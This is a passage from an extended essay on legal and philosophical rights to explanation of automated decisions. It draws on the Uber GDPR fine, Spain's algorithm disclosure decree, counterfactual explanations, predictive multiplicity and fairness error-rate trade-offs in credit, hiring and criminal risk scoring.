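On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. Drivers had lost access to their accounts, and so to their income from Uber, when software flagged them for suspected fraud or customers rated them too low. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent exclusion. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people under Article 13, and reports that Uber has since ended the breaches.

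CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, says that no human took part in the decisions. Uber is appealing the fine and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the fine stands, it will be the second-largest under the GDPR, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

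The Uber case shows that the remaining steps of accountability can work without much help from individual explanations. A French human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The authorities could then obtain Uber's records, which no single driver could have done. The investigation covered practices from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited up to eight years for a decision. They would have to claim compensation separately.

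European regulators read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects to a decision. Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change this reading. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Companies there may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

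Since 5 October 2026, employers in Spain have had to tell each worker in writing about automated systems, without waiting for a dispute, according to *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026). If a system helps to decide matters such as pay, working hours, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain its criteria and operating rules. New employees must receive the information before they start, while existing ones can request it and should get an answer within 30 working days. Employers cannot just refer workers to a law or a collective agreement.

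The Spanish decree entitles workers to an explanation of the rules but not of a particular result. It covers only employees, so it doesn't help applicants rejected by software, though data protection law may. Spain's data protection agency told one company that it needed risk checks and genuine human review before using an AI tool to screen applications. The European Data Protection Board, through which national authorities coordinate their work, plans an action on recruitment in 2027.

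### Whether companies can comply without explaining anything

Górski doubts that these rights change much in practice. Companies may tell people too little, such as only that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as a list of formulas and weights without relating them to the person's situation. Either way, the company appears to comply and the person learns nothing useful. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" and argues that lenders should also have to justify their decisions legally. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly argues that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match.

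The European consumer organization BEUC disagrees. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it calls Article 86 essential for accountability, enforcement and redress.

Górski's description fits what Dun & Bradstreet told CK, but the Court of Justice has ruled out such empty compliance. It held that "equal weighting" explained too little and that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU's right to explanation now has real content, but finds no such right in India.

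Companies may be unable to meet even a clear legal standard. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law. They found that each area calls for different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them, particularly correctness. This is a serious problem if companies must explain what their systems "actually applied". It also gives lenders a legal reason to consider Rudin's advice to use a model that needs no separate explanation.

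*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanations of a credit decision, argues that an explanation should make the decision understandable and also help people verify that it was lawful and fair. Telling an applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan makes the decision understandable, but does little to help them verify that it was lawful and fair.

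Górski may nevertheless underestimate what a purely technical explanation can do. In one of his examples, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved them if they had been 50 or younger. This explanation is evidence of age discrimination, even though it is useless as advice and contains no legal argument. A lawyer or regulator could supply the argument.

The Uber case suggests that the most useful fact may simply be whether a human took part in the decision. The finding of unlawful automation depended on this, and the authority could establish it without knowing how the software weighed customer ratings. Article 86 lets people ask about the role of the AI system in the procedure. An employer could answer truthfully without understanding its model, and a rejected applicant would learn whether anyone had read the application.

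## Whether an explanation lets a person contest or change a decision

An applicant who learns why a lender refused her can accept that the refusal was correct and change something before she applies again, which is called recourse. She can instead argue that the refusal was a mistake and ask the lender to reverse it. Researchers call her ability to do this contestability.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, since the applicant trusts the lender's model and wants advice. Contesting a decision is backward-looking and adversarial, because the applicant is searching for a mistake that the lender may not want found. Advice to pay off some debts helps an applicant who wants recourse, but not one who thinks the lender got her income wrong.

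### Using one statement for both purposes

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people both contest decisions and change them. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have been enough. An applicant who does earn £30,000 learns whether a pay rise would make it worth reapplying, while one who earns £50,000 learns that the lender has the wrong figure. Without the explanation, she might have to check tens of thousands of records to find the one that mattered.

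They wanted companies to give counterfactuals to anyone who asked, after approvals as well as refusals, and whether or not a human had taken part in the decision. They also suggested that, because lenders replace their models, a lender could promise to approve anyone who met the stated conditions within a set period. They accepted that counterfactuals do not supply the statistics needed to test a system for bias.

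### When the advice does not fit the applicant's life

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that people can change a feature only indirectly, through actions that usually affect other features too. The imaginary lender's applicant, who had an income of 30,000 euros, a debt ratio of 45 and 8 months in the job, needed 35,500 euros to pass, or 37,500 if she had to start a new job to earn it. If she waited a year for a raise instead, she would gain six points for the extra time in the job and need only 32,500. A higher income would probably also lower her debt ratio, but all these figures assume it stays at 45.

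Software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision usually compares features by how widely each one varies in the training data. A year in a job might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. Staying in a job to qualify for credit could mean turning down another job with better health insurance.

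The advice can also fail because of the model. A model might score people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long does worse. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who follows the advice may qualify only for an expensive loan, and the lender could choose its counterfactual to get the most profitable rate.

To give better advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her life to help her control it. The lender could instead let her try out changes herself, but she might work out the model. If she knew that the imaginary lender used a weighted sum, she could recover the whole formula from the scores returned by four well-chosen queries, though a complex model would take far more.

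Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest giving lenders a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer has to a client. They further suggest research on what earlier applicants did before a lender approved them, which would show which changes people can actually make.

Advice about easy changes can hide a person's grounds for contesting a decision. A lender might truthfully tell an applicant that she would be approved if she earned more, even though the decision depended mainly on her race, which she cannot change.

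### Three standards for the same decision

A person who contests a decision has to say in what sense it is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes three decisions a lender could reach about one applicant.

| Decision | When the lender approves |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | The applicant would in fact repay |
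| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ |

Here x is the applicant's true features, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays. The lender has only the recorded features, x̃, and its model's estimate of the probability, p̂. The threshold, τ, reflects how much risk the lender accepts.

"Normatively correct" refers only to the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay, which need not be fair. A refusal can be epistemically correct and still normatively incorrect. For example, everything about an applicant may point to default, but she later wins the lottery and would have repaid. The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model is wrong, the records are wrong, or both.

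Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to rank four complaints from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the applicant would have to show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender is wrong about whether she would repay |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features call for a different decision |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender would decide wrongly about someone with similar features |
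| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone with similar features |

Only the top two give the lender a reason to reverse its decision. Nearly every model makes some errors, so an error about a similar person doesn't show whether the lender was right to refuse this applicant.

### Why an odd explanation is weak evidence

People often notice a suspicious decision because its explanation conflicts with a rule of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same answer. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German loan records, deliberately letting it grow too complex. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The tree was right on 68 per cent of new cases, while approving everyone would have been right on about 70 per cent.

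If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the model's answers must be wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which. In an example adapted from the paper, the threshold for approval is 50 per cent and an applicant's true chance of repaying is 20 per cent. The model estimates 40 per cent and refuses her. For a similar person with a true chance of 26 per cent, it estimates 52 per cent and approves. The applicant was correctly refused, and the error she has found is the other person's approval.

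LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one around a single case, gives even weaker evidence. For the German applicant, it showed that a larger loan request raised the estimated chance of repayment. Most people would expect the opposite. If they are right, and LIME's approximation is close enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong for at least one similar applicant, though its decisions might still all be right. A lender that requires a 50 per cent chance of repayment is correct to refuse someone whose true chance is 40 per cent, even if its model estimates 20 per cent.

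Anchors looks for a short rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer. In one such rule, for another model trained on the German data, the model almost always refused people who had a certain type of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose we are sure that people who want such long loans should get them if they have enough savings. Ten people in the training data met the conditions of both rules, so the model must be wrong about some applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, shows only an error nearby.

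Their counterexample is a person the rule of thumb does not cover. If the applicant has the savings herself and the rule is correct, she was wrongly refused. But she could have argued that from the refusal alone, without the explanation from Anchors, so the example gives little support to the idea that she would win her case because of the explanation.

Huang and Grote require less of an explanation. They consider a decision contestable if a person can present enough evidence to start a review, even if that evidence isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. A sensible loan officer would surely review a refusal if asking for slightly more money turned it into an approval. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

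Freiesleben and colleagues limit their formal results to errors about facts and probabilities, so the results don't cover discrimination. A candidate has a strong complaint if an employer's software would have selected him for an interview had he been white, even if it correctly predicted that he would do badly in the job.

### Wrong records

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a mistake in the records. Suppose the lender's applicant earns 36,000 euros, but someone typed 30,000. Her correct score is 72 − 45 + 4 = 31, which is above the threshold of 30, so the refusal should be reversed. The lender could defend it only by casting doubt on its own formula.

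Correcting a mistake changes the decision only if the mistake is large enough. If she earned 34,000 euros, the correct score would be 27 and the lender would still refuse her. She therefore needs to see the recorded figure and have the lender run the model again with the right one. Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not get his score recalculated.

A counterfactual might have alerted her to the mistake. If the lender had told her that an income of 35,500 euros would have been enough, she would have seen that she already earned more. But being told to reduce her debt ratio to 34 would not have revealed the mistake. Huang and Grote point out that a clerical error can affect any feature, so nobody can know in advance which counterfactual would reveal it. They recommend that lenders ask applicants to check their records.

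### Equally good models that disagree

Developers could usually have built many other models that predict about as well as the one they chose. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when such models give the same person conflicting predictions. Our lender, for example, might have had a second formula, just as accurate on past loans, that gave the debt ratio half the weight and had a threshold of 40. Under that formula, the refused applicant would score 60 − 22.5 + 4 = 41.5 and get the loan. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that a bank in this position may find it harder to justify using the model that refuses her.

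Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how often similarly accurate models conflict in ProPublica's COMPAS data. A model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which competing model a court used. Meyer and colleagues cite an estimate of 69.4 per cent for decision trees.

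Freiesleben and colleagues use this disagreement between models to calculate a minimum probability of error. Suppose a lender could have ended up with any of 100 equally well-supported models, of which 60 refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 of the models are wrong, and if she should not, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

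Disagreement between models is better evidence that a decision was arbitrary than that it was mistaken. This minimum can never exceed 50 per cent, so on its own it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is also the same whether the lender's model is in the majority or the minority. An applicant refused by 10 models and approved by 90 seems to have a better case than one refused by 90 and approved by 10, but the minimum is 10 per cent for both. Models that agree can also all be wrong. For example, every model trained on the pneumonia records might have learned that asthma was a good sign.

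Disagreement may also be less common than the COMPAS figures suggest. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied prisoners in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 new scorecards of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two scorecards picked at random gave a person the same result 91 per cent of the time, even though their weights differed considerably. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70 per cent of people, and most of the remaining people had scores close to the threshold.

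That still leaves about 30 per cent of people for whom the choice of scorecard could matter, not far from the 44 per cent in the COMPAS data. A wider search might have found more conflicts. Singh and Castillo also think they reduced disagreement by allowing only scorecards in which progress in rehabilitation lowers the risk score, and by looking for ones with similar error rates across groups.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the scorecards. They call this a "built-in appeal" because it automatically grants what a successful objection would have won. This rule wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43 per cent for the single scorecards they started from. But it missed 31 per cent of those who did return, compared with 17 per cent for the single scorecards. Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off because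 an overestimate harms the person being scored. The argument is weaker for loans, since a borrower who cannot repay is also harmed by being approved.

### Evidence that the model ignores

An applicant can also point to something relevant that the model does not use, such as never having missed a rent payment. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student whose professor accuses her of cheating, and who responds with drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. Unlike a model that uses only a fixed set of features, the professor can take this new evidence into account, even if the accusation was reasonable given the student's answers alone.

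According to a theorem in the paper, lenders with ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they use more evidence. As written, this holds only if the threshold for approval is a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 90 per cent chance, and 200 applicants each have a 91 per cent chance. It approves them all, and 18 default. If the lender had new evidence that half of them have a 99 per cent chance and half an 83 per cent chance, it would refuse the second half, including 83 people who would have repaid. One person in the first half would still default, so its wrong decisions would rise from 18 to 84.

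The principle still holds if we weigh mistakes as the lender does. A 90 per cent threshold implies that one default costs as much as nine missed good loans. By that measure, the total cost falls from 162 (18 × 9) to 92 (9 + 83). More evidence serves the lender's aims, but it does not necessarily increase the number of deserving applicants who get loans.

In practice, no model includes every kind of evidence an applicant might bring, so she has to persuade a person that hers changes her chances enough to alter the decision. An explanation can at least help her find the right evidence. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the prediction depends on his diet, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people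 with too much iron. Without the explanation, he would have had no reason to mention the disorder. He also needed to know how diet and thalassaemia affect iron levels to see that it was relevant.

### Letting people choose the questions

A company that chooses which counterfactual to give can leave out embarrassing ones, so Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case concerned employers' use of personality tests. He would have wanted to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. Hearing that a PhD would have got him one would not have helped. Even the relevant counterfactual would have been only part of his case, because he also had to show that his illness had affected his test result and was irrelevant to the work.

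The number of questions can grow quickly. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the law and the model could help people choose which questions to ask, but this would be expensive. Companies would also have to limit the number of questions to protect their models and the privacy of the people in the training data.

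*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a limit of about 50 queries to the model, of which 10 to 15 would cover the standard protected characteristics. In an invented example, Maria, aged 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer would then have to justify the difference. The company would have to run the queries on the same version of the model that rejected her, and regulators would need to check that the model did not behave differently during tests, as some cars did in emissions tests.

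Privacy International found that some hiring software gives identical CVs different scores, so a single changed score might be due to chance. Maria would have to repeat each query several times, which would soon use up the 50 she has.

### How often challenges succeed

Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions from 19 countries, dating from 2012 to 2025. In the 120 that had ended, the people challenging the decision won 101 of the 109 in which they had some access to evidence about the system, such as its inputs or its results for other people, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. A win could be a judgment, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars.

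The quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 94 per cent won after a detailed explanation, 92 per cent after a partial one and 94 per cent after none. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

These figures cannot show that access to evidence causes people to win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and companies may settle when the evidence looks bad for them. The classification also builds in part of the result, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the person could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if the claim was general. People with specific claims would probably win more often anyway. Stewart classified all the cases alone, and two of the published tables differ slightly on how many people lost.

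Challengers lost eight cases despite having access to evidence. Six of these were against online platforms, which an American law shields from liability for what their users post. The successes are weak evidence of what an ordinary applicant could achieve alone, because government agencies and well-funded campaign groups brought 85 of the 120 completed cases and had access to evidence in every one.

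The collection also leaves out people who never complained or who gave up after writing to the lender, so it cannot show how often people challenge automated decisions. The handful of complaints under New York's hiring law cannot show this either, because researchers found few notices telling candidates that employers used such software.

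## Explaining one decision and justifying the whole procedure

Someone who contests a refusal usually argues that the decision-maker got her case wrong. But she may also believe that nobody should decide such cases this way, even if the software works as its developers intended. Loomis raised this kind of objection when he complained that the court had used data about other people to sentence him. Deliberation, the last of the five aims Kasirzadeh listed in 2019, would let everyone with a stake in a system discuss whether its use is justified.

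### What Nora could ask

Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a fictional job applicant who is competent but whom a neural network trained to predict job performance from CVs recommends rejecting. Nora wants to know the true reasons for the rejection, not just a story that makes sense of it. In the 2021 version of the argument, Kasirzadeh sorts Nora's possible questions by stage.

| Stage | What Nora could ask |
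|---|---|
| Training data | Whose records did the network learn from, and would a larger or more varied set have changed the result? |
| Learning process | Would the network have reached another result if it had learned in a different way? |
| Objective | What did the developers tell the training to optimize, and how did that affect the prediction? |
| Representation | Why did the company describe her with these measurable features and not others? |
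| Output | Which of her features caused the rejection, were correlated with it, or would have reversed it if they had been different? |

Most explanation methods deal with the last row. They might show that Nora's short stays in earlier jobs counted against her, or compare her with Aron, who had a very similar CV but longer stays and got the job. Kasirzadeh calls answers to the other questions design explanations, because they concern choices that people made before the network processed Nora's CV. If the company had trained the network only on applicants under 24, for example, the network would have learned different patterns than from applicants of all ages.

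The 2019 version adds the target variable, which in Nora's case is length of stay. Nora could ask why someone who does unremarkable work for ten years should count as a better employee than someone who does excellent work for three.

Nora could also question the use of statistics. An insurer can set a premium for one driver because losses across thousands of drivers are predictable, even though it can't predict when that driver will crash. Kasirzadeh argues that such mathematical facts partly explain the result for each individual. The company has therefore judged that patterns among other applicants are a good enough reason to reject Nora.

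### Why the features are not enough

A feature attribution divides a finished model's output among its inputs, so it takes the choices made in building the model as given. One company might use how long applicants stayed in earlier jobs to predict how long they will remain, and another might use it to predict their sales. Both could truthfully tell Nora that her short stays lowered her score the most. She could not tell from this which outcome her score was meant to predict, although short stays are more obviously relevant to how long she would remain.

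An attribution also leaves out anything the company never recorded. Kasirzadeh imagines that Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances and that her society thinks this should matter in hiring. If the company records only her age, education, gender and time in her last job, even a perfect account of how those four features affected her score will omit what she overcame.

Kasirzadeh gives the real example of a healthcare system that measured how much patients would benefit from extra care by predicting what their care would cost. This measure led to worse decisions for black patients. If hospitals spend less on one group than on others with the same illnesses, software that predicts costs will treat that group as healthier. A patient who learned that low past spending had reduced her score would have an accurate explanation, but she might not realize that the system was using cost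 as a measure of need.

Feature-level explanations can still start a discussion. The Austrian employment counsellor voted against scoring job-seekers after learning what one feature stood for. But someone had to explain this, because the counsellor would not have learned it from the feature's name and weight.

### Reasons, values and stakeholders

Kasirzadeh's framework connects the reasons, values and stakeholders needed for such a discussion. The reasons are explanations of both features and design. The values are the assumptions people use to judge whether a reason is acceptable. The stakeholders include the system's developers and operators, the people it scores and the people whose data trained it. Kasirzadeh adds ethicists, social scientists and other critics, whom an earlier list of stakeholders had left out.

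When the company compares Nora with Aron, the reason it gives is that he stayed longer in earlier jobs. Why Aron is the right person to compare her with is a question of values, since comparing her with someone else would have highlighted another difference. If Nora had taken time off to care for a relative, she might want the company to compare her with other carers. A sociologist might point out that most carers are women. The company would then have to defend its comparison or change it.

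After discussion, some people might conclude that statistics should not be used to decide at all. In 2019 a 96-year-old man, Mr Coella, told a Rhode Island court that he had been speeding because he was driving his disabled son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. Kasirzadeh doubts that a neural network could learn to make such a judgement. This doubt is less persuasive now that language models can read a story like Coella's and recommend leniency, but a court would still have to decide whether it wanted software to make such decisions.

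The framework helps people find what they disagree about, but it does not include a method for settling the disagreement. Kasirzadeh has no experimental evidence that the framework improves discussion, and suggests testing whether people judge explanations differently when they know the values behind a system's design.

### Choosing which errors to equalize

No evidence can make a prediction certain, so Kasirzadeh argues that someone has to judge which errors matter most. The dispute over COMPAS's error rates involved a judgement of this kind. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula that shows why nobody could avoid it:

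FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula applies to any group of people whom a score divides into high and low risk.

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score labels high-risk.

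The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The product of these two amounts is the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose a court uses a score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,200 people. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

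| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 420 | 252 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 280 | 168 |
| False-positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The formula gives the same rates: 1 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.47 for group A, and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.20 for group B. The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get the label as those in group B.

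The court could equalize the false-positive rate at 0.20 instead, but one of the other measures would then have to differ.

| What is equal in both groups | What differs |
|---|---|
| PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.3) | FPR: 0.47 in group A, 0.20 in group B |
| FNR (0.3) and FPR (0.20) | PPV: 0.78 in group A, 0.60 in group B |
| PPV (0.6) and FPR (0.20) | FNR: 0.70 in group A, 0.30 in group B |

With the second option, the same label would mean a higher risk in group A than in group B. With the third, the court would miss 70 per cent of reoffenders in group A. The second option also requires a more accurate score for group A. Without one, the court could equalize those two rates only by making more mistakes about group B. As long as the base rates differ, all three measures can be the same in both groups only if the score never wrongly labels anyone high-risk.

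A man in group A who would not have reoffended might learn that his four earlier arrests put him over the threshold. That explanation could be true under any of these options, so it gives him no reason to prefer one. To judge the court's choice, he would need to know the error rates for both groups and why the court equalized some of them and not others. He might also ask whether the base rates reflect offending or the number of police in his neighbourhood.

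Employers face the same choice. If applicants from one group are more likely to leave within a year, an employer that screens for length of stay cannot equalize all three measures either.

The company that builds the score may now make this choice. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that the head of Northpointe could tell its engineers to use a different understanding of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, anyone who wanted that much influence over bail decisions had to go through legislatures or courts.

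### Reasons that citizens could share

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as fairness and accuracy. They look for better accounts in theories of what makes a state legitimate, including public reason.

In 2018, Reuben Binns applied the idea of public reason to algorithms. As Huang and Grote describe it, rules and decisions must be "justifiable by common principles" and must not depend on controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. A lender could defend using a feature by showing that it predicts missed payments, since people with very different moral views can accept that lenders need to be repaid. Marking down gamblers because gambling is a sin would rely on a claim that citizens could reasonably reject.

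This requirement would exclude some reasons, but it would not determine which error rates the court should equalize. Citizens can reasonably want a label to mean the same thing for everyone and innocent people to face the same risk of a mistake. Public reason would at least require the court to state which principle it had followed.

### Knowing the rules well enough to defend oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules, to plan ahead to meet them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things. He never learns what crime the court accuses him of, so he can neither defend himself nor work out what he should have done differently.

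Vredenburgh compares him with teachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009, the city introduced a scoring model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

Vredenburgh argues that a limit on decision-makers becomes a right if it protects an important interest from a real threat, and does so better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden. The argument applies to institutions with power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Unlike Kim and Routledge's argument, it does not rest on the trust involved in consenting to data processing, so it can also support a right for someone like Loomis.

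The right covers two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation describes what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay their loans. If a feature predicts repayment without causing it, a causal explanation is more useful than a counterfactual about the model, because changing that feature might improve an applicant's score without making her better able to repay.

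People need to know the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself, because they often cannot tell from the rule alone that it is bad. Some employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns only that she was rejected because of her credit score might assume that the employer had a good reason. If the employer had to state its reason, she or someone helping her could look for evidence that credit scores indicate trustworthiness, a link that Vredenburgh doubts.

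Kyle Behm got such help from people he knew. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh wants people to have free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that said "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which signature was missing.

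Vredenburgh argues that a general description of the rules is often enough to correct mistakes. The Australian system Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she had no work and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had published the method, people could challenge their debts without a detailed account of their own case. Lazar adds that a class action against the government showed that the system should not have used this averaging rule.

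Nora might get less from this right than the teachers. Vredenburgh accepts more abstract explanations when institutions distribute benefits than when they impose harms, and considers rejection by one employer less serious than one refusal of credit. American discrimination law requires an employer to justify its procedure only when there is evidence of unfairness, and Vredenburgh thinks this difference from credit law is defensible. But a single rejection would be more serious if every employer used the same software. Similarly, Vredenburgh thinks it would be less important for people to understand any particular credit-scoring model if there were a variety of them.

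### Explaining power to the people who authorize it

Lazar thinks decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person the decision is about. A public authority that uses software to allocate benefits or detain defendants exercises power over people. Even if its ends are good, it must follow proper procedures and have the authority to act. Lazar bases these requirements on individual freedom, equality between people and a community's ability to govern itself.

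These requirements are of little use if nobody can check whether they have been met. In one of Lazar's examples, a town secretly uses software to pick 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The constable cannot prove the appointment, so you have no more reason to obey than if a stranger had given the order. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

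The authority must therefore be able to explain its system to any reasonably competent citizen. It does not have to send everyone an explanation of every decision. But it must be able to show:

- which rules the software applied, and whether anyone altered them to suit it
- what data it learned from, and whether that is proper evidence for the decision
- whether a slight change in the data, or an equally good model, would have given a different result
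- who made each choice in its design, and who authorized them to do so
- what value judgements the design contains.

The choice of which error rates to equalize would come under the last of these. Lazar suggests that making the reasons for such choices public, so that people can object to them, may matter more than whether every citizen could accept those reasons.

Lazar argues that a community does not fully govern itself if it cannot know why officials act in its name, even if the outcomes are good. Lazar compares it to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. We would not say that this person governs their own life as fully as someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

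Lazar's argument is most convincing for courts and public agencies. It fits Nora's prospective employer less well, because citizens have not authorized the employer to act on their behalf. It would apply more naturally to a vendor whose software screened most of a country's job applicants, because the vendor's design choices would then work much like employment policy.

*Beyond transparency* argues that two common ways of explaining government algorithms, counterfactuals and transparency, are presented as empowering individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. The paper proposes explanations that help the public examine how officials use their power and who is responsible. Vredenburgh's free experts could create a similar dependence if an agency chose and paid them itself.

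### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Other writers would separate justification from explanation altogether. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who consults an expert cannot justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

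*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) similarly distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act. In the paper's example, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infection, because he thinks this is easier than going to his doctor. This explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

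Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons but don't give them. A hospital could still give a patient, Tom, normative reasons for his place in a kidney queue, such as how urgently he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and a rule against considering race. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it. They add that an explanation can destroy trust, as it would if patients learned that an otherwise fair kidney algorithm penalized people who drive red sports cars.

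This example also suggests a problem with their conclusion. Nobody can object to the rule about sports cars until someone discovers it, and a hospital that did not know about the rule could sincerely give Tom an excellent justification that did not describe the system it was using.

The problem recurs in their example of a flu outbreak. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that it refuses treatment to black patients four times as often as to white ones. Babic and colleagues say that this might be acceptable if the white patients really were sicker, but not if the system often failed to recognize illness in black patients. The hospital therefore needs to know why the imbalance arose before it can tell whether its justification holds. An audit that compared the scores with independent diagnoses might reveal this without examining the model's inner workings, so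 the hospital would need evidence about how its system behaves, but not necessarily LIME or SHAP.

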